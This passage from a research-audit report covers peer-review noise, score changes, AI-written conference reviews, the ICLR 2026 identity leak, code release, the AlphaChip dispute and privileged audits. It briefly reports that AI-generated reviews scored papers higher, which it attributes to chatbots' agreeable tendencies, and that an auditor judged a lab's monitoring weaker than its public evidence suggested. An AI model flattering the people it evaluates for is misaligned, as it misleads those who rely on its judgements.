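Selections for talks or spotlights are even less repeatable. Two committees reviewed each paper, and one set of committees selected 29 papers while the other selected 25, but they agreed on only three.

### How much of a score is about the paper

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a single score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. They split each score into three parts:

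score = quality + leniency + opinion

A review score has three parts. Quality is the part that all reviewers of a paper share, leniency is a reviewer's habit of scoring every paper high or low, and opinion is a reviewer's view of a particular paper that the other reviewers don't share. The variances, which measure how much each part differs from score to score, were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for opinion. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores is opinion.

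That estimate may be too generous to reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence note that the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none), close to the 0.50 they expected from their model, which is 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27). But 0.50 is the model's prediction for two single reviewers. Each committee had at least three, and averaging three scores cancels out much of the individual opinion, so the model predicts a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, between the averages. For averages of three scores to have a correlation of only 0.55, quality would have to account for about 29% of the variation in a single score.

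Huang does a similar calculation for 2021 and gets 26% if papers had four reviewers and 32% if they had three. These figures are probably below 50% partly because reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and their opinions converge. A model that uses data from only one committee will wrongly attribute this convergence to the quality of the papers.

The same problem affects Huang's main result, an estimate of how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, which has never run a two-committee experiment. Huang fitted a model to the public scores of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 and used it to simulate two committees for each paper. They disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend. As a check, Huang compared the simulation for 2021 with that year's NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while NeurIPS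 observed 26.6%. The true figure for ICLR is therefore probably a little higher than the estimate. The check would not have revealed a larger underestimate, because a simulation with much noisier reviewers also passed it.

Scores are also poor predictors of which accepted papers will become influential. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of 414 accepted papers and their citations seven years later. They found one among the rejected papers they could trace, and concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not good ones. However, citations measure attention, not correctness, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high.

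### Scores that change after the rebuttal

Reviewers usually keep their scores after authors reply. Kargaran and colleagues compared scores before and after rebuttals and found that 81% stayed the same at ICLR 2024 and 75% at ICLR 2025. Nearly all the others went up. Because most papers have four reviews, the average score still rose for 51% of papers in 2025. ICLR accepted 56% of those papers, compared with 8% of the ones whose average stayed the same.

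To see how much this could affect decisions, the team ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttals. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, and nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttals fell below that cutoff afterwards. This is only a rough guide, because area chairs don't simply accept the papers with the highest averages.

The best predictor of whether a reviewer would raise a score was the initial score, since low scores rose more often. The next best was the average of the other reviewers' scores. A reviewer who gave a 3 when everyone else gave a 6 was more likely to raise the score than one whose colleagues also gave a 3.

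This may be peer pressure, and area chairs often encourage reviewers to reach a consensus. The reviewer with the low score may also have misunderstood the paper and learned from the others. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews, so they don't claim to know the cause.

The figures for papers that ICLR chose for talks are particularly hard to interpret. Disagreement between reviewers shrank by 41% in 2024 and 48% in 2025 for these papers, compared with 9% to 10% overall. ICLR chose them after the discussion, and a paper with three high scores and one low one has a better chance of a talk if the low score rises. Choosing papers this way would produce some of the extra agreement by itself.

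A raised overall rating is weak evidence that the reviewer now trusts the experiments. In 2025, reviewers raised the overall rating in 10,728 reviews but changed the separate soundness score in only 1,325 of them (12%). The soundness scale has few steps, so it may miss small changes of mind. Even so, the reviewer's written reply is a better place to look for the reason the rating rose.

Anyone who wants the original scores has to save them before reviewers overwrite them, and Kargaran and colleagues found many changes within an hour of the release. They have published the score changes they recorded for 2024 and 2025, with gaps for under 5% of papers.

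Researchers who use only the final scores can pair them with review text written before the scores changed. For example, a reviewer may write that the baseline is too weak and give the paper a 3, then raise the score to 6 when the authors add a better baseline, but leave the review unedited. The public record then shows a critical review with a favourable score.

Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, tested how much changes to review scores matter, using reviews from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that keeps every version. Reviewers had changed 29.7% of their overall scores. Lu asked four language models to guess the score from the review's text. The model that best matched the original scores was not the one that best matched the final scores.

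The papers are worth saving too. Lu warns that the original drafts for ICLR 2024 and 2025 may no longer be available, but Kargaran and colleagues say that OpenReview keeps old versions of the PDFs public.

### Reviews written by AI

When the ICLR 2026 reviews came out, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of those he received, and asked for help on social media. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, then ran its detector on all of the roughly 75,800 reviews. It labelled 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half.

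Pangram has a commercial interest in a striking result, but it also tested the detector on more than 10,000 reviews from ICLR 2022, before AI writing tools were widely available. The detector labelled 12 as edited with AI and none as fully AI-generated. With none in 10,000, the true rate of such false alarms is very likely below 0.03%. Even at 0.03%, false alarms would account for only about 23 of the 15,899 reviews.

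The check can't show how the detector treats a kind of review that hardly existed in 2022, in which a reviewer reads the paper carefully, makes rough notes and asks a language model to turn them into a review. Such a review would express the reviewer's own judgement in the model's words. The 21% is therefore better evidence of who wrote the text than of how many reviewers didn't read the paper.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It ran two AI-text detectors on every review, told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to take this into account when judging the quality of the review. It didn't say how many reviews it flagged.

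An academic estimate for an earlier year makes Pangram's figure more believable. Huang cites Liang and colleagues, who estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the rate doubled in two years.

If Pangram is right and the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews had at least one (1 − 0.79^4), and about 20% had at least two. This matters when counting how many reviewers made the same point, because two reviews from the same language model may repeat the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the paper separately. AI reviews can also miss serious errors, as they did in the *ProReviewer* test.

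Plagiarism Today also reports that fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones. Pangram attributes the difference to chatbots' tendency to give agreeable answers. That is plausible, but the two groups weren't scoring the same papers, and comparing AI and human scores for each paper would be more convincing.

### Whether openness makes reviews better

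Reviewers may take more care when they know strangers will read their reviews. To test this, Rao and colleagues compared reviews from ICLR 2023, which was fully open, and NeurIPS 2022, which was partially open. They chose these conferences because both had finished reviewing before ChatGPT came out. They randomly picked one review for each accepted paper, 4,244 in all, and had GPT-5 assess them.

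| Measure | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements about the paper that are correct | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| The paper's main claims that the review mentions | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| Criticisms that the reviewer supports with evidence | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| Reviews with at least one incorrect statement | 60.6% | 77.9% |

The first two differences are too large to be due to chance, although Rao and colleagues describe one as small and the other as very small. The third could easily be chance.

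The difference in correctness may have come from the method. GPT-5 was given only the latest version of each paper. If a reviewer complains that the animal program was never tested on photographs taken at night, and the authors then add that test, anyone who reads only the final paper will think the reviewer was wrong. Rao and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-5 the authors' replies, which showed what had been added. But ICLR's discussion lasted about six weeks and NeurIPS's only two, and ICLR authors posted more replies. GPT-5 may therefore have had more evidence that ICLR reviewers' criticisms were correct when written.

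The comparison also isn't between open and closed reviewing, because NeurIPS reviewers knew that their reviews would become public if the paper was accepted. Any benefit of openness could therefore have improved both sets of reviews. The conferences differ in other ways too, including who reviews for them, and Rao and colleagues call their results preliminary. A conference could settle the question by telling a random half of its reviewers that their reviews would be published.

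The last row of the table may be the most useful to an auditor. If GPT-5's judgements are roughly right, most reviews contain at least one false statement about the paper, even at the better conference. So when a reviewer says an experiment is missing, an auditor has reason to check the version the reviewer read.

A reviewer's stated confidence is a poor guide to which statements to trust, because its correlation with correctness was only 0.16. Review length had a slightly higher correlation, 0.30. Rao and colleagues call both correlations statistically insignificant, but this must be a mistake, because chance would almost never produce a correlation of 0.30 in over 4,000 reviews.

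### What researchers say about open reviewing

Rao and colleagues' survey covers benefits that are hard to measure from the reviews themselves. About 75% of respondents said they sometimes found public reviews or comments useful for papers they had neither written nor reviewed, and 58% said they had learned from public reviews how to write their own. About 70% of PhD students reported learning this way, compared with 40% of professors. 57% of respondents thought open reviewing led to fairer decisions, and 8% thought the opposite.

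Of the reviewers asked, 48% said they felt more motivated to write a good review when it might become public. Most didn't think the possibility of publication changed how critical they were. About 12% said they were more critical under open reviewing, and 6% said less.

A third of reviewers feared that someone could identify them from a published review. A reviewer's writing style or favorite topics might reveal who they are. Among those who feared this most, 26% said they toned down their criticism and 17% said they were harsher. Public reviews may therefore omit some of the objections an auditor would most like to read, but probably not many, because this group is a minority.

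Support for openness falls sharply for rejected papers. Only 27% of respondents wanted conferences to release all of them, and 28% of authors said they sometimes avoided conferences that do. The 28% figure is probably too low, because the survey went to people who had taken part in ICLR 2025 and so missed researchers who avoid ICLR altogether because of its openness. Response rates were also low, at about 11% for reviewers and 6% for authors, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer.

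Some authors said they hold back papers they know aren't finished, which counts in favour of openness. About 39% of respondents thought openness discouraged reviewers from handing the whole job to AI, while 11% thought it encouraged them. Pangram's figure comes from a fully open conference, so any such deterrent is limited, but nobody has a comparable count for a closed one.

### Bias against resubmitted papers

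The most common reason authors gave for avoiding fully open conferences was that a public rejection would hurt the paper's chances elsewhere. Since another committee would have rejected about half of accepted papers, many good papers need a second attempt. If the next reviewers know about the first rejection, a paper's bad luck at one conference can hurt its chances at the next.

*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a randomised experiment. The team invited students at leading US universities to review a machine-learning paper and promised those who did well a place among the reviewers for ICML 2020. The offer was genuine, but the participants didn't know that the team was also studying bias.

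A total of 133 people reviewed 19 papers, each with a short checklist on its first page. For half of the participants, chosen at random, the checklist stated that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. The others saw the same paper without that line.

Reviewers who knew about the rejection scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also gave lower marks for quality, clarity and significance. The difference for originality was smaller and could have been due to chance. If one reviewer were picked at random from each group for the same paper, the one who knew about the rejection would give the higher score 42% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

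This seemingly small effect can matter because many papers are close to the acceptance threshold. Stelmakh and colleagues point to ICML 2012, where papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as those with 2.33. With three reviewers, that is a difference of one point from one reviewer. Some of the sixfold gap must reflect real differences in quality, so the effect of one biased point would be smaller.

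Reviewers may have reason not to ignore an earlier rejection completely, because it carries some information. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 22.7% for all papers. But the authors may have fixed the problems since then. A reviewer can also judge the paper directly, and shouldn't need to know about the rejection.

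The experiment is a limited guide to open reviewing. Nearly all the participants were students or recent graduates, and experienced reviewers may behave differently. The checklist also showed the rejection to every reader in the first group, whereas reviewers at a real conference would have to come across the old submission or search for it. How often they do so is unknown, but a few of Rao and colleagues' respondents said that after they had substantially revised a rejected paper, the next conference's reviewers sent back word-for-word copies of the old public reviews.

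### The ICLR 2026 identity leak

Rao and colleagues closed their survey on 7 September 2025. Less than three months later, reviewers' identities were exposed, as some had feared, though not because their reviews had been published.

The fault was in the part of OpenReview that lets other programs request data. A search for user profiles could return the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs who should have been anonymous, according to an OpenReview statement quoted in Atoms' *openreview leak 2025*. The fault affected every conference on the site, whatever its policy on openness. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned against retaliation, and the ACL, an association that runs conferences on language processing, threatened to ban anyone who used the leaked names.

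According to ICLR's published timeline, the conference learned of the fault on the morning of 27 November 2025, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had collected the names for over 10,000 ICLR submissions, and the file was circulating online. ICLR stopped reviewers from editing their reviews that afternoon and had the public copies of the file taken down by 1 December.

ICLR was especially vulnerable because its reviewers were still discussing the papers. A person with the file could look up who had written a critical review and contact them before the decision. Some authors and reviewers tried to collude. ICLR also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. Early on 28 November, it discovered that one user had named the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments. OpenReview deleted the comments and blocked the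 user, and ICLR froze public commenting.

Stopping further changes wasn't enough, because ICLR had received reports that people may have known about the fault since 11 November, when the reviews came out. Any score changed since then could have been changed under pressure. The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would be far too much work. Instead, by the end of 28 November, OpenReview had restored every review's text and scores to their state at the start of the discussion, and ICLR had assigned a new area chair to every paper so that nobody with the file would know whom to pressure.

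The new area chairs had to read the original reviews and discussion and judge what the outcome would probably have been. ICLR later reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. This is reassuring about the decisions overall, but doesn't rule out mistakes on individual papers. ICLR also banned community members it found had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers.

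The restoration protected the decisions but removed honest changes from the public record along with the suspicious ones. If reviewers in 2026 behaved as they had the year before, about a quarter of the scores would have changed by the end of the discussion. The decision to accept a paper with low scores may therefore look strange even when its authors had answered every objection.

OpenReview also normally displays each reviewer's last score, but for 2026 it displays the first. In 2025 the average rose from 4.78 for first scores to 5.15 for last scores. Someone who compared the displayed scores for 2025 and 2026 could therefore mistakenly conclude that papers had become worse or reviewers stricter, and ICLR's new rating scale would add to the confusion. A fairer comparison would use the first scores from both years, including the 2025 scores that Kargaran and colleagues saved.

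## What audits cannot reach, and what happens after they find an error

About half of the papers at the largest machine-learning conferences have no usable public code, so outsiders can check little beyond the text and tables. Hicsonmez and colleagues measured code release from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. A language model looked for a code link in each of 55,377 papers, and a program tried to copy any linked repository. The model then read the files to check whether the code could train or test the method.

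The team reports a marked fall in 2025 at all five conferences. Its own counts show this for training code, but not for code in general:

| Conference | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 | Any code, previous edition | Any code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 49.3% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| CVPR | 43.3% | 38.7% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| ICML | 40.5% | 39.4% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
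| ICCV | 46.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| NeurIPS | 47.2% | 36.4% | 51.0% | 49.3% |

The last two conferences in the table, which were also the last to meet in 2025, have by far the largest falls in training code. Part of the fall may therefore come from authors who had not yet uploaded their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked up citations for the papers in January 2026, a few weeks after NeurIPS ended, and they may have copied the repositories at about the same time. Counting the 2025 papers again a year later would show how much of the fall is permanent.

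The NeurIPS figures for 2025 also look less reliable than the others. The program failed to copy 41% of the links the model picked, up from 25% the year before. The team says the model sometimes picked links to other people's tools.

Authors who withhold code often say they had no time to tidy it or that the developer has left. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject both excuses, arguing that if the code is a mess, the results may be too. They have more sympathy for companies with legal or security concerns. They also found that papers with code average more than twice as many citations as papers without it, though this doesn't prove that releasing code attracts citations.

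### Obstacles that remain when the code is public

Private data can stop an audit even if all the code is online. For example, outsiders who recomputed METR's time horizons could not test for one possible bias.

Training costs also limit audits. SAI estimates that a full rerun of a typical ICML oral paper costs $8,900, which is more than most volunteers can spend. Even at STAI-X, where the authors cooperated, time limits stopped some of the checks.

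When a study uses a commercial model, even a well-funded auditor who gets a different score can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the company has changed the model. Once the company retires the model, as happened with four of the ICML papers that SAI checked, nobody can rerun the study. Readers can still rescore saved answers, but nobody can confirm that the model gave those answers.

Outsiders also can't be sure that the released code produced the result. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) had this problem when auditing the program that chooses posts for users of X, the social network. X published much of the code in 2023 and added a large update in 2025. The researchers started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They reached 13 dead ends, where the program depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. In one place the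 public code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it, but X can override that number on its own servers. Grok, X's language model, now helps rank and filter posts, but its weights and instructions are missing from the release.

The repository also contains code that the current system no longer uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in this unused code, and they would have counted them as further dead ends if they hadn't checked whether the live system could reach them. Researchers' repositories can have the same fault on a smaller scale, and a careful auditor could waste days on a file that had nothing to do with the paper. If the released code reproduces the published number, that is good evidence that it is the code used for the paper, though a different program could give the same number.

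### The dispute over Google's chip-design method

Private data, expensive training and incomplete code have prolonged a dispute over a chip-design method that Google published in *Nature* in June 2021. Designers have to position a chip's large blocks, called macros, such as memories, before software places the many small components around them. Mirhoseini, Goldie and their colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a program that places the macros one at a time. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers on all key measures.

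Measuring a finished layout is slow, so the program learns from an estimate called the proxy cost. In later tests outside Google it was

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

where each part is on its own scale and lower is better. Before working on a new chip, the program practises on other chips. For this pre-training, Google used 20 blocks from its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has never released them.

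Google published the code in January 2022, seven months after the paper. It released two components only as compiled programs, which readers can run but not read, including the one that calculates the proxy cost. The code also differs from the paper in places. For example, according to the paper, the program's input includes the number of storage elements between two parts of the chip, but in the code it includes only which parts are directly connected.

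An early challenge came from a group inside Google that included Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout. The group wrote that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, beat the new method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves it. It also keeps some that make the layout worse, though fewer as the run goes on, to avoid getting stuck early on a mediocre layout. A Google committee declined to publish the study, saying that the experiments didn't support the conclusions. Markov (2023) later argued that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting substantially undermined the *Nature* paper.

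Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's method from outside the company and found that human experts usually did better. Andrew Kahng had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and written an enthusiastic commentary on it. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), *Nature* added a note on 20 September 2023 saying that it was investigating the paper's performance claims, and retracted the commentary the next day because Kahng's assessment had changed. The same article says that Google fired a researcher after he questioned the paper, and that he called the company's claims fraudulent in a lawsuit.

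In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean deny any misconduct. They cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator says the researcher admitted having no evidence of fraud. They also point out that Markov's published criticism didn't disclose that he had co-written one of the studies it relied on, or that he worked for a company that sells competing software.

Google's main technical objection is that the San Diego team skipped pre-training, which it compares to judging a Go program that has never been trained on a game of Go. According to Communications of the ACM, the team answered that nobody could replicate the paper's pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 blocks used for it nor the code. Google replied that pre-training just means running the program on several chips, which the code had always allowed. Both statements can be true, since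 anyone could have pre-trained the program on other chips, but only Google could repeat the pre-training described in the paper. Google had also said in its guide to the code that, on one public chip design, training without pre-training gave results at least as good as the published ones.

*Nature* ended its investigation in Google's favour. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as telling them in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal published an addendum by the authors and removed its note. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced that Google had named the method AlphaChip and released a set of pre-trained weights.

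With those weights, the San Diego team could answer most of the objections. A journal accepted the team's new study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| Setting | Google's paper | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released weights |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
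| Graphics chips | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Cheng and colleagues still used less hardware than Google. They argue that this only makes training slower, and they allowed for it by training for up to twice as many rounds as Google's guide suggests. Their results can also be compared directly with Google's on Ariane, a small processor and the only 7 nm design Google has published. Google reports a proxy cost of 0.787 for it. The team got 0.761 with the pre-trained weights and 0.772 without them, both slightly better. This makes it hard to argue that the team ran the program badly, at least on that design.

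Simulated annealing got 0.750 on the same design. Repeated runs on a similar design had a standard deviation of about 0.010, so its lead over AlphaChip could be luck. Luck can't explain the difference in computing cost, though. At the Google Cloud prices the team quotes, the AlphaChip run would cost about $1,800 and the annealing run $36. On a version four times as large, they would cost about $6,200 and $32, and annealing again had a slightly lower proxy cost.

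The team then compared the methods on three other designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better on timing, measured by the total amount by which signals miss their deadlines. The paper says AlphaChip won six of the nine cases on this measure, but the paper's table shows five. Human experts beat AlphaChip on most measures for the two larger designs.

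Proxy cost also predicted chip quality poorly. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts, its rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.09 with total timing problems. The two sides disagree less about this than about the rest, since Goldie and colleagues accept that the correlation is weak and say that this is normal in machine learning.

These results make it unlikely that the lack of pre-training explains the 2023 findings. A reviewer and several other researchers have independently reproduced the annealing results. But the partial release still leaves important questions open:

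- Did the program beat Google's engineers in 2021? The chip blocks used in that comparison are private.
- How much can pre-training help? The released weights rescued one large design on which training from scratch had failed. When the team tried its own pre-training on more varied examples, the program failed to settle on a solution, and nobody outside Google can see what Google did differently.
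- Did it beat commercial software? Goldie and colleagues describe a blind internal test on 20 blocks in which it beat one leading product 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They say the software licences forbid publishing the comparison. In the San Diego tests, a commercial program produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine cases.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU, and *That Chip Has Sailed* treats this as strong evidence that the method works. Their use shows that Google's engineers considered the layouts good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing or a commercial program would have done worse on the same blocks.

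The critics had trouble sharing files too. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit descriptions behind some of the 2023 results and never received them. The 2025 study publishes its scripts and data, but it reports its 12 nm results only as ratios, to protect the manufacturer's secrets.

### Unreleased models and privileged access

Google's partial release at least gave both sides something to run. When a laboratory keeps a model private, the usual alternative is to give a chosen auditor access. METR published such an audit of Anthropic in November 2026, titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

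Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't repeat the estimate or check whether the factor of two holds under different assumptions. Outsiders did run that kind of check on METR's own time horizons.

METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic, which is some reassurance. It said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In an October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, it said examples withheld from the public version made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably, so reviewers with privileged access can find things that an open audit would miss.

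But a mistake by METR would also be harder to find. In the Chinchilla case, readers could notice a wrong multiplication in the auditors' own paper because it gave all the numbers. When evidence is redacted, the best substitute is probably a second auditor working separately with the same data, though the company would still choose what to show them.

Readers can check some claims about an unreleased model without access to it, such as a mathematical result with a written proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts describing an internal model's results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Readers can't check a benchmark score from the number alone.

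### Requiring logs and saved predictions

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will ever force authors to release their code, so they propose requiring only the logs of each paper's main experiments, the model's saved predictions and the program that scores them. A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper and rerun the scoring. The conference would then publish a rating beside the paper, such as "consistent" or "inconclusive". Conferences could begin with the logs, which most researchers already keep, and add the scoring later.

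The team measured five minutes to an hour per script. At that rate, rerunning the scoring once for each of the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 would take between about 1,600 and 19,500 hours. That is a lot of volunteer time, though far less than the reviewing itself, and the team suggests giving the job to only one reviewer per paper. Reading the logs would take additional time.

The plan's main weakness is that results can be forged. To fake a score of 84% on 100 photographs, an author needs only a file with 84 correct labels and 16 wrong ones. The scoring program will print 84%, and the file won't show whether any model ever ran. Forging the logs too takes more work, because the training curves, running times and final score have to be consistent. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that the checks aren't secure against fraud, but argue that they would still make fraud harder and that an author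 caught with forged files would have no excuse.

Some honest mistakes would get through too. Running the scoring program would immediately reveal a missing square root, because the output would differ from the number in the paper. But the gzip study's program prints exactly the published figure, and a reviewer with five minutes might not notice that its tie rule accepts either of two labels. Requiring a saved file with one final answer per test item would help, since the reviewer could then score those answers with separate code.

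Authors could ask for an exemption if their data are private or their output files are too large, among other reasons. The exempt papers would often be the ones that are already hardest to check. Because some repositories say "code coming soon" for years, the plan would also have a reviewer check that each promised link leads to actual code by the time the conference opens.

### Corrections, retractions and continued citation

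When an audit finds a serious error, the authors mostly decide what happens next. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a paper after accepting it, and no standard way to attach a correction. The conferences can't make authors withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. Journals have more options, and *Nature* used some of them in the chip dispute, but it took a year to follow its warning note with an addendum.

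Retractions are very rare. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nag, Roy and Sudhier that found a retraction rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for papers on AI and machine learning. This rate is a poor measure of how many papers are wrong. If 5% of papers had an error serious enough to overturn their main result, at most one in 100 of those would have been retracted. The true share is unknown, but the audits and automated checks described earlier leave little doubt that it is well above one in 2,000.

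Retraction doesn't stop people from citing a paper either. In the same study, some papers received up to eight times as many citations after retraction as before. That is the extreme case, and a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to be cited beforehand. Some of the later citations may also be warnings about the paper.

A paper can mislead readers for longer if nobody retracts it. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

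An error can also spread through a formula. In 2020, OpenAI researchers studied a simple way of improving a language model's answers, which is to generate n answers and keep the best one. They gave a formula for how far this moves the model's output from what it would normally produce:

distance = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, the formula gives 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64. But if the model always gives the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true distance is zero. Later papers showed that the formula gives only an upper limit and that the true distance can be much smaller. Several studies had already used the formula as an exact value. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has gone back to check whether those studies' results change.

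Critiques get much less attention than the work they criticise. One published in *Distill*, an online journal, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Public comments on OpenReview are even easier to miss, and other sites that host a paper may not show that it was withdrawn from OpenReview, as happened with the Apple benchmark.

### A conference track for refutations

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the large conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewers and standards. It would accept papers that challenge earlier work, even when that work's numbers are reproducible. One of their examples is research predicting that language models will collapse as they train on text written by other models. The result follows from the assumption that each new model trains only on the previous model's output. Critics found little or no decline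 when real text stayed in the training data.

Conferences already accept some critiques as ordinary papers, but according to the proposal for a new track, reviewers of ordinary papers are often indifferent to the work under attack or have ties to it. Anonymous reviewing is also awkward when the evidence includes a public argument between the two sides. A special track could invite the original authors to respond and link each critique to the paper it concerns. The link may be the most useful part, since readers who would never look for a critique would see it.

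Others may fear that a track for refutations would reward nit-picking and personal attacks. The proposed rules would therefore reject papers that deal only with minor details or with who deserves credit for an idea. This could exclude some useful criticism. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues cite a critique arguing that the main contribution of an award-winning ICML paper had been known for eight years. A conference that read their rules strictly might reject that critique.

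Refutations can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a defence against adversarial examples called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not robust, then found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. The proposal recommends strict reviewing to address this, possibly with several rounds of discussion between the two sides. Publishing the refutation's code would help at least as much, because the original authors could then look for mistakes themselves.

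A track that judges critiques partly by the influence of the work they criticise would also leave most errors uncorrected. A faulty table in a paper that few people have read won't justify a conference talk, but the next person to build on the paper still needs to know about it. For these cases, conferences could offer dated correction notices on the papers' own pages, which would be quicker, take less work and not require a new track.

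NeurIPS has since adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge as an official track, which provides a venue for some of this work. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that such efforts focus too much on whether a result can be reproduced. To support this argument, they wrote a sample submission re-examining a paper that ICLR 2025 had chosen for a talk. Using the paper's own evidence and further experiments with its code, they concluded that the evidence doesn't support the central claim.
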